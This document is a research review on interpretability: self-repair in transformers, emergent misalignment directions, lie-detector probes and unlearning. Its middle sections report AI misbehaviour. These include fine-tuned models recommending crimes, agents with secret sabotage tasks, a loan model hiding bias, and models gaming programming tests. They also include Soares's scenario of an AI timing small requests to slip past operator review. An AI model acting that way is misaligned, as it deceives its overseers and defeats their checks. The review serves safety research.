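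Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. The two results may not conflict, because Ahmad and colleagues measured the margin between two answers, which is usually smaller than a single answer's logit, so rescaling increases it less. They also swapped activations instead of removing them, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

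Suppression matters more in IOI. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the correct name, one of which is in the three-edge core. These heads attend to whichever name the model already predicts and lower its score. Removing the name movers weakens that prediction, so the heads lower the score less, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found single neurons that behave the same way, though different neurons do so on different text.

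Backup heads attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) measured the eight backup heads' combined contribution to the margin, which rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits when the name movers were removed. Holding the backup heads at their original output lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits. So the backup heads make up for some of the loss, but they were already contributing to the margin in the intact model.

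Ahmad and colleagues argue that one rule covers all of this apart from the rescaling. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the preference for the right verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons, from its normal value (λ = 1) through no information (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). For most of the later neurons and other directions they tested, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

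$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of 81 such directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of those, meaning the contribution grew as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions *counterweights*. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that an ablation only releases opposition that was already there.

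The straight lines are good evidence against a backup mechanism that stays off until the signal disappears. They are weaker evidence that every case involves a head that stops opposing the answer, because a backup head that goes from helping a little to helping a lot also has a negative slope.

### How much of the loss comes back?

In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later layers restored an average of about 70% of the lost score after ablations in the middle layers. Individual cases can differ widely from such an average. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text and found that the model could compensate almost fully for the loss of a head at one word and hardly at all at the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted how much the ablation would hurt performance.

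Larger models may repair less. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, adjusting each ablation so that the lost direct contribution was similar. They then repeated it while freezing the heads that had compensated most. Four of the models show the pattern, with all numbers in logits:

| Model size | Direct contribution removed | Loss in margin | Loss with backup heads frozen | Loss with backup and suppressing heads frozen |
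|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The two smaller models did slightly better after the ablation, while the largest lost about two thirds of what the researchers removed. One reason is that suppressing heads normally take away more in small models, about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model compared with 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so an ablation can release more. Backup heads still matter in the largest model, where freezing them removed another 0.30 logits, but the compensation there involved 34 heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

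This result comes from one task in one family of models, although a second family showed a similar trend. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model recovered only about a third of its loss, far less than the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found earlier in a model of about the same size. They removed whole layers rather than selected heads and used a different task, so size isn't the only thing that matters. Twelve billion parameters is also small by current standards.

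Milder damage has the same effect. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten heads in the smallest model at very low precision, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### What single ablations miss

A researcher who ablates components one at a time will underestimate the importance of a name mover head, because other heads compensate for its loss. They will also underestimate the backup heads, which do little until the name movers are ablated.

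An ablation can also have a small effect without any other component compensating. In network C, which contains A and B side by side, B gives the same correct answer whether or not A is present. Researchers can distinguish this from self-repair by comparing the remaining components' outputs before and after the ablation.

Gong and colleagues proved that no score based only on the intact model and on removing components one at a time can always distinguish a silent backup from a part that does nothing. Their solution is to remove the known route, S, and then test every other component u again:

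$$\text{growth}(u)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ after }S-\text{effect of removing }u\text{ alone}.$$

In network C, removing one of B's hidden units normally causes no errors, but removing it after A is gone causes one, so the growth in errors is 1. For a useless unit, the growth would be 0. On IOI, ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group alone.

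Joint ablation requires the researcher to know one route already, and removing many parts can break a model for unrelated reasons. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers plus the eight heads their method ranked highest. The resulting margin was 0.99 logits away from the one they got by removing the documented backups. When they used eight random heads instead, it was 1.24 logits away, which isn't much worse, although removing the random heads disturbed the model's other predictions more.

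Freezing has a similar weakness. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, freezing both kinds of head produced a loss twice as large as the contribution that Gupta and colleagues removed. Some of that loss must come from harmful changes elsewhere in the model that the frozen heads would normally offset.

Setting a component to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 2, favors neither. Setting the neuron to 0 on the true statement pushes it past the value for "false", so the model receives an exaggerated signal that the statement is false. On the false statement, the same ablation strengthens the correct signal. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that the strength of each ablation depends on the data and is not set by the experimenter.

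Patching in activations from an input with a different answer gives the researcher more control than removal, and it can find parallel routes that removal misses. If we run network C on a = 0, b = 0 and give A's hidden units the activations they have on a = 0, b = 1, the output flips to 1. Patching B's hidden units instead has the same effect. We can therefore tell that either half can produce the answer, which we could not learn by removing just one of them.

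This test fails when the output changes only if two components both change. Components that counteract others also oppose an inserted signal, so the measured effect may still be too small. A patch may also activate a dormant pathway. The forum post *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments* suggests repeating an experiment on weakened versions of the network, such as copies saved earlier in training. If the effect persists in those versions while the intervention no longer harms performance, the effect is less likely to be an artifact of the experiment. The post reports no results.

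### How does this compare with animals?

Self-repair differs from the slower compensation that biologists study, such as the switch between sodium channels that took several days in mouse pain neurons. A language model's weights are fixed during a run, so it cannot compensate in that way within one. The nearest equivalent is recovery after further training.

A closer parallel comes from the simulated pain neurons, where Nav1.8 took over from Nav1.7 after the first spike in a single burst. The cell made no new channels, but the existing ones were now operating under different conditions, much as a backup head is when the name movers' signal is missing.

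Self-repair and routes that were already active, like the two halves of network C, affect the first test after the ablation, while slow regulation shows up only in longer tests.

### Did models learn to repair themselves?

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate for missing parts because of *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. But the model that McGrath and colleagues studied also compensated, even though it was trained without dropout. This puzzled McGrath and colleagues, since a model in normal use never loses a layer, and using parameters to prepare for that would be wasteful. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would reward robustness.

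Judging from its known causes, a model's compensation for a removed part looks mostly like a by-product of other processes. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of layer normalization. Suppression seems to serve a purpose other than compensation. In GPT-2 small, the main suppressing head makes the model less overconfident. In the smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, and Gupta and colleagues think suppression may exist to correct this excess.

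Backup heads are harder to explain this way. Rushing and Nanda propose the *iterative inference* hypothesis, in which each layer improves on a running guess and many heads can do a job if it hasn't been done yet. If an early head does the job, later heads don't repeat it. This fits their observation that backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. But they also noticed that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads or heads that attend to the previous word, so the hypothesis can't describe every head.

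In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a learned behavior that could easily be mistaken for repair. In five of seven model families, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The pattern was absent 5% of the way through one model's training and present by 21%. When the researchers doubled a layer's output, the next layer canceled more of it. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes added to the residual stream in the direction of the missing output.

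They suspect that layers produce several possible meanings for a word and the next layer removes the wrong ones, though they didn't test this. Whatever its purpose, this mechanism operates in undamaged models. It can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 lacks it but still has backup heads. A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, remove random heads throughout the training of one, and see whether that model repairs itself better.

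## Do unwanted behaviors in language models come from one mechanism?

Models trained on different kinds of bad advice change internally in similar ways, and a fix from one can work in another. But in one test, a fix from a model trained on insecure code made a model trained on bad medical advice worse. The evidence for a single mechanism behind deception is weaker. Many lie detectors fail outside the settings they were trained in, although recent ones trained on much more varied lies do well in several new settings.

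Even when models share an internal signal, they may not share whatever produces it.

### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it affected 20% of answers to eight selected questions but 6% of answers to a broader set of 48, so rates from different studies aren't comparable.

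Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for the change inside a model that makes it misaligned. They averaged a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers. This gave them a *direction*, a list of numbers that researchers can add to the residual stream or remove from it. Adding it made an ordinary model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned.

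The directions from different models were also similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports this figure but disputes how general the result is.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025; a different Wang from the IOI study) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. They compared the model before and after with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most on the test questions and added each one to the original model to see whether it caused misalignment.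 They then focused on the ten with the strongest effects.

The researchers called the strongest feature the *toxic persona* feature because it normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. They could tell all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones by how much the feature's activity had risen. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual tests still found no misalignment at that level. The researchers suggest that models learn to imitate many characters during their original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it.

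But the toxic persona feature doesn't explain all the bad behavior. It led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. A feature for satire did increase factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement. No model's mix of bad behaviors matched the effect of any single feature.

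Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Adding a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and single features could also return misaligned models to nearly normal behavior. The researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

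Nadaf's study suggests that the relevant structure exists before the fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. From these differences, Nadaf extracted a *subspace*, a small set of directions.

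Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. But the model trained without the subspace also did not give the narrow bad advice in its training data. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from learning the bad behavior at all, not just from spreading it to other subjects.

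### Where the shared direction fails

Li and colleagues compared directions from models trained on a wider range of data. One dataset had the model express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice as computer code without changing its content.

| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
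| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

The high similarities therefore seem to depend on the format of the data. The same content also produced roughly half as much misaligned behavior when written as code. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across tasks. For example, a model trained to be a bad tutor tutored badly in many subjects but misbehaved less when asked for a critique.

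A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that two models have nothing in common, because these directions include everything that differs between a model's good and bad answers. Suppose that each direction combines a shared part of length 1 with a part of length d that is specific to the training data, and that all these parts are at right angles. The similarity is then

$$\frac{1}{1+d^2},$$

which is 0.8 when d is 0.5 but only 0.2 when d is 2. The shared part is the same size in both cases. This may be how the toxic persona feature could be active in both the code and the advice models of GPT-4o.

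The result of an intervention is harder to dismiss. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If the two directions were unrelated, removing the insecure-code direction should have had little effect. Its removal may have taken away something that was restraining the medical model, or it may just have disrupted the model. Li and colleagues could have checked for disruption by also removing a random direction.

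Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is stable enough to have one internal signature. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was sensitive to minor properties of the training data and that no internal measurement consistently predicted when it would begin. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately across eight models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in very different ways, so a direction that lowers the overall rate could still leave some behaviors in place.

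### A shared signal or a shared cause?

In network C, which contains A and B side by side, the final unit is a *bottleneck* because both routes pass through it. A and B are still different mechanisms, even though the final unit's activity is the same whichever one is working, and deleting the unit stops both. A *common cause* would be something earlier, such as a single unit that both A and B depended on.

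The direction that Soligo and colleagues found could be a single mechanism or the shared output of several. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice might change different early parts of a model that all write the same "answer like a villain" signal to the residual stream. An engineer who only wants to block the behavior may not care which is true, as long as every route passes through that signal. But the distinction matters for predicting which training data will cause the behavior and whether a new route could bypass the block.

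Nadaf's results suggest that misalignment doesn't depend entirely on the persona subspace. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval of 17% to 52%. The model may have other ways of producing bad answers, or removing the subspace may be less effective once the model is misaligned. We can't tell which from this experiment.

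Nadaf also looked for degeneracy in the loss landscape but found no flat direction. The loss rose more steeply along the persona directions than along random ones. Either way, the shape of the landscape doesn't show how many routes the model has.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked further upstream, at attention heads, in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* They fine-tuned separate copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice, and extracted a direction from each. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from each fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the residual stream toward that model's direction.

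Three heads were among the top five in all three models. This is very unlikely to be chance. All the selected heads were in a block of six layers with 96 heads, and three random sets of five from that block would have only about 0.01 heads in common on average. Giving the five heads in each model their original outputs again reduced misalignment considerably:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the five selected heads restored | With random heads restored |
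|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Giving one model the outputs of these heads from another restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred.

This is good evidence that the models share more than a final direction. But a head's output depends on everything before it, so the three heads could themselves be a bottleneck a few layers earlier. The three datasets are also very similar, and all the models came from the same starting model and random seed. Checking whether the same heads matter after training on insecure code would be a more demanding test.

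In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well through a different solution that caused less broad misalignment. They found no good alternative, which suggests that training strongly favors one kind of solution, though a different method might still produce another.

### Do lie detectors work in new settings?

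A *probe* is a classifier trained on a model's activations, here to tell lies from honest statements. If all lies shared an internal signal, a probe trained on one kind should detect the others. Researchers usually score a probe by the chance that it rates a random lie above a random honest statement. This score, called AUROC, is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect probe.

In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about history also identified its lies about geography and science perfectly. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognize only the template.

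von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) designed tests for this kind of mistake in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. In one, the model had to answer a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer broke the rule, "(13)", while the wrong one followed it, "[11]". A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would therefore take the correct answer for a lie. Two other tests separated truth from how likely the model was to give an answer, and from what a character in the prompt believed. All eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests.

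Many of the probes also failed when models played characters such as flat-earthers. Those failures are more debatable, because a model playing a flat-earther isn't obviously lying. The researchers' own probe passed all three tests after training on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. It was a simple linear probe, so the earlier failures may have been due more to training data than to the lack of a common signal for truth.

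In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude that deception takes several forms that need different probes. A single general probe improved AUROC by 3.2 percentage points, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 10.8 points. The second figure is inflated because they chose the best probes after seeing the results. However, tests on artificial data suggested that a similar gain is possible when the type is known in advance.

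*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contained a statement that the model had reason to believe was false. They tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

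In another test, two models denied having a particular secret goal, but only one of them had it. A probe distinguished the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, although the visible text did not reveal which were false. An earlier study had found probes ineffective in this setting.

The method may explain part of this success. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and the answer "No." The probe then judged whether that answer was false, so it could catch very different kinds of sabotage by detecting the same kind of lie. This is a clever way to build a monitor, but it doesn't show that the sabotage itself had a single mechanism. Some of the probes were also small transformers that could use many layers and words at once, so they may have learned several signals instead of one.

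### Can a model deceive without a deceptive part?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why there might be no deception mechanism to find. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators, but it isn't trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player's bluff fits the definition because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

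Their argument has roughly three premises:

- Whether an act is deceptive depends on the beliefs and goals behind it.
- Different internal processes, such as a learned reflex and a deliberate plan, can produce the same misleading act.
- A belief or goal can be a pattern in a system's overall behavior, with no single part that represents it.

The example for the third premise is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another piece behind it. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, but the program doesn't need a "discovered attack" component to play them. It may just search through possible moves and repeatedly find that discovered attacks are good.

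The first premise follows from the definition, and a model that Smith and colleagues discuss illustrates the second. The model summarized loan applications for another model that decided on them. Training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities but penalized it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. This could be a plan to hide the bias or just a habit that training reinforced. They think a habit is more likely.

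Smith and colleagues present the third premise as a possibility, not a finding. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results count against it for one part of deception, since a probe could often detect whether a model believed its own statement. But people can also deceive with true statements, and a model that tells users what they want to hear, regardless of the truth, could mislead them without believing it had said anything false.

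Nate Soares makes a more pessimistic argument in his essay *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He imagines an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab and has been trained to shut down deceptive thoughts. The lab is slow to start on long instructions because human operators review them. The AI can't think about avoiding review, so its attempts to fix the delay keep stalling. Another part of the system detects the problem and translates it into an abstract puzzle about a network, as it has done with many harmless problems. The solution is to send a dozen small requests first and wait for a particular weekday, which happens to be when the operators check less carefully.

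No single step was deceptive, but together the steps got around the operators. Soares doesn't expect events to unfold exactly this way. He argues that misleading the operators really would help the AI reach its goals, and that a capable problem solver is good at discovering such facts. Training can block particular thoughts about deception, but blocking general skills, such as looking at a problem differently, would make the AI much less useful. If he is right, deception is an extreme case of degeneracy, because a capable model can build a new route to it whenever someone blocks an old one.

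The loan model offers some support for this. The penalty blocked the obvious route to bias, but the reward for bias remained, and the model learned another route through further training. Soares's AI, by contrast, puts one together while it is working. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found that models trained to cheat on programming tests became more deceptive in other ways, such as confidently answering questions that required tools they didn't have. This shows deception spreading from other training, but that training taught cheating, which is not a harmless skill.

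Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes might not catch the AI in Soares's story. Their sabotaging agents had explicit instructions, so they had the information to recognize "No" as a false answer. Soares's AI never directly considers that it is avoiding review. If someone asked whether it had avoided review, it might answer "No" without believing the answer was false.

The argument doesn't rule out a detectable signal. The AI's abstract puzzle includes how carefully each operator checks its work, and a good enough probe might detect that. Smith and colleagues also say that today's models usually have to write out a complicated plan to carry it out, which lets monitors read the plan. They don't expect this to remain true of more capable models.

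### Are models too complex for this kind of explanation?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the whole search for mechanisms is a mistake. They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behavior of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, the model could probably have been much smaller. A simplified explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

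Critics also say that interpretability research has a poor record. One popular method for showing which parts of an image mattered to a model produced almost the same pictures after researchers randomized some of the model's layers. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The argument about size is persuasive against explaining a whole model, but less so against explaining one behavior. The IOI circuit explains much of how GPT-2 small picks a name without explaining anything else the model does. Hendrycks and Hiscott also conclude that individual parts reveal little, because models often keep working after losing entire layers. But researchers discovered backup heads, one reason models can keep working, by studying individual parts.

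The OpenAI team published its work on persona features a month after the essay. The work answers the claim that the field has produced almost nothing useful, though it wasn't written as a reply. The researchers said that sparse autoencoders had helped them make progress faster than simpler methods would have. They acknowledged that this was a fairly easy case, because they already knew which behavior they were looking for and could produce it reliably.

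A reader who had studied a small fine-tuned model replied more directly in the comments on the essay. In that model, 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed one at a time, as the critique would predict. But some groups of features that were active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The reader concluded that researchers could use the same tools to study larger patterns.

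Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns across many neurons, an approach they call representation engineering. The direction that Soligo and colleagues found is one such pattern, so it supports representation engineering at least as much as it supports the search for circuits. Researchers working at this level don't have to trace every upstream route. But a direction found in one setting doesn't always work in others, as the insecure-code models and the failed lie detectors show.

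## What does it take to remove a behavior that has several routes?

To stop a behavior, an engineer has to disable at least one part of every route that can produce it, so missing a single route is enough to fail. But most documented failures may have a simpler cause. The usual ways of making a language model lose knowledge seem to block access to it without erasing it, and brief retraining brings it back. Some of the most durable methods control what the model learns in the first place or train a fresh copy afterward, and neither requires finding the mechanism.

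### Cutting every route

Suppose a model has four parts, a, b, c and d, and the minimal sets of parts that can produce an unwanted behavior are {a, b}, {b, c} and {d}. Removing b disables the first two sets, but the behavior continues because d can produce it alone. Removing b and d stops the behavior, while removing a, b and c doesn't, even though that takes more out of the model.

How many cuts the engineer needs depends on how much the routes overlap. If they all share a part, one cut is enough, as with the final unit of network C, which both halves need. If no two routes share a part, five routes take at least five cuts, and the engineer has to find all five first. If a search finds each route with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is

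$$0.9^5\approx0.59.$$

For a 90% chance of finding all five, the search would have to find each one about 98% of the time.

Real searches probably don't miss routes independently. For example, if the test prompts never trigger certain routes, the search will miss all of them. Depending on how the misses cluster, the chance of finding all five routes could be from 0.5 to 0.9. The engineer also usually doesn't know that there are five, and so can't tell when to stop looking.

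Self-repair fits this argument, because a backup head that takes over after an ablation belongs to another sufficient set. Further training is harder to fit in, because it can create a sufficient set that didn't exist when the engineer made the list, much as pain neurons can come to depend on a different sodium channel within days.

### Does knowing where a fact is help to change it?

The engineer also has to know which parts produce the behavior. For factual knowledge, a common method is *causal tracing*. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the model's encoding of "The Space Needle". In one case this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time, and the layers that raise the probability of "Seattle" again supposedly carry the fact.

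In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether those layers are also the best place to change a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly and edited them with ROME, which rewrites weights in one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

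One reason for the tiny gain is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact. Across all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

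They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten others contribute, because every layer adds to the residual stream. The best layer to edit when changing a fact could therefore be far from the layers that normally supply it.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found something similar for truthfulness. Following an earlier study, they picked 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads because probes could use those heads' activations to tell true answers from false ones. Nudging the 16 heads made the model more truthful, while nudging 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set, the random sets often did just as well. They also picked 24 heads at random and edited them one at a time. Five of these worked as well as an edit to all the heads, and none of the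 five had stood out in the probe test.

These should not be counted as five mechanisms for truthfulness, because an editor can insert a signal through any head that writes to the residual stream, whether or not the model normally uses that head for truthfulness. Adding a behavior takes only one working route, so success at adding it is little evidence of what one would have to remove to eliminate it.

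Finer searches for where a fact is stored have done better. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons, and reports more successful edits and fewer changes to similar but unrelated facts than methods based on causal tracing. Location also matters more in some architectures. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate memory in which one site controls each fact, and disturbing a different site leaves recall of that fact intact. The model reads the same site when it needs the fact as one step of a longer question, so an edit there can carry over to the longer question. In ordinary language models, an edit at one site isn't guaranteed to carry over in this way.

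### Erased or just suppressed?

*Unlearning* means training a model to lose some knowledge or ability while keeping the rest. One method trains the model to perform poorly on the unwanted text. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's activations on that text toward a random direction. Afterward the model does badly on questions about the subject, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

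Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that can reveal hidden knowledge. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Retraining couldn't have taught the model the remaining facts, so if the model could recall them, it must still have had them after unlearning.

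The unlearned facts did come back. After unlearning, the researchers retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For every unlearning method they tried on knowledge from the model's original training, its accuracy was at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This percentage somewhat overstates how much knowledge the retraining recovered, because the questions were multiple choice and a model that knew nothing would still get some right. But accuracy stayed high after retraining even when the unlearning had been strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

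An exception was the random birthdays that the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. After two of the three unlearning methods, their recovery rate was below 35%, which may be little better than guessing. Studies that test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore make it look more durable than it is.

Later work has mostly confirmed the problem. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with questions related to cyberattacks. RMU cut the model's accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, and retraining on other questions raised it to 54.6%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can also bring back forgotten content, and attributes this to similarities in syntax.

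In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorized secret came back within one to three training steps, no matter which part of the model the researchers had edited. This alone is weaker evidence, because they trained on the secret itself and the unedited model also needed two steps. But a probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model.

Suppression is a simpler explanation for all this than degeneracy. If the model had a second working route to the knowledge, it would have kept answering right after the unlearning. Suppose that in network C we set the weights from A and B into the final unit to zero. The network then never outputs a 1, although A and B are intact. Retraining only has to restore those weights, and the right answers return even for inputs that weren't in the retraining data.

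*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes an explanation for language models in which unlearning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and relearning a few of those facts reopens it for the others. Models also recovered forgotten knowledge in fewer steps when it was still more accessible before relearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) gives more direct evidence from networks that learned logical clauses. After researchers erased a clause and fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses, the weights moved almost straight back along the path they had taken during the erasure. The network seems to have reopened its old route instead of building a new one.

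Xiao and colleagues offer a geometric version. A model's activations on the unwanted text vary mostly along a few directions that many examples share. Unlearning mainly changes those directions, and relearning reverses them first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k is

$$1-e^{-c\sigma_k^2T},$$

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. By the time relearning has undone 90% of the change along one direction, it has undone only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

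They therefore designed an unlearning method that avoids the dominant directions. Combined with two earlier techniques, it lowered accuracy on the cyberattack questions to 25.9%, and retraining raised it only to 31.6%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%, whereas RMU had cut it to 52.8%. So durable unlearning may be possible in an existing model, at least against this kind of attack.

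A model that resists relearning hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that their test could fail if unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, since restoring access to one fact wouldn't help recover the others. Resistance can also mean that unlearning has badly damaged the model in general, which *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) checks for in its attacks on 11 unlearned models.

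### Editing where the knowledge enters

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that where researchers edit a model does matter, if they choose the location by the right criterion. Earlier work had divided factual recall into two stages. Certain MLP blocks retrieve stored information about a subject and add it to the residual stream, and later parts extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing selects parts by their effect on the answer, so it tends to identify the extraction stage. An edit there leaves the fact in the stream, where other parts may still extract it if the question is worded differently.

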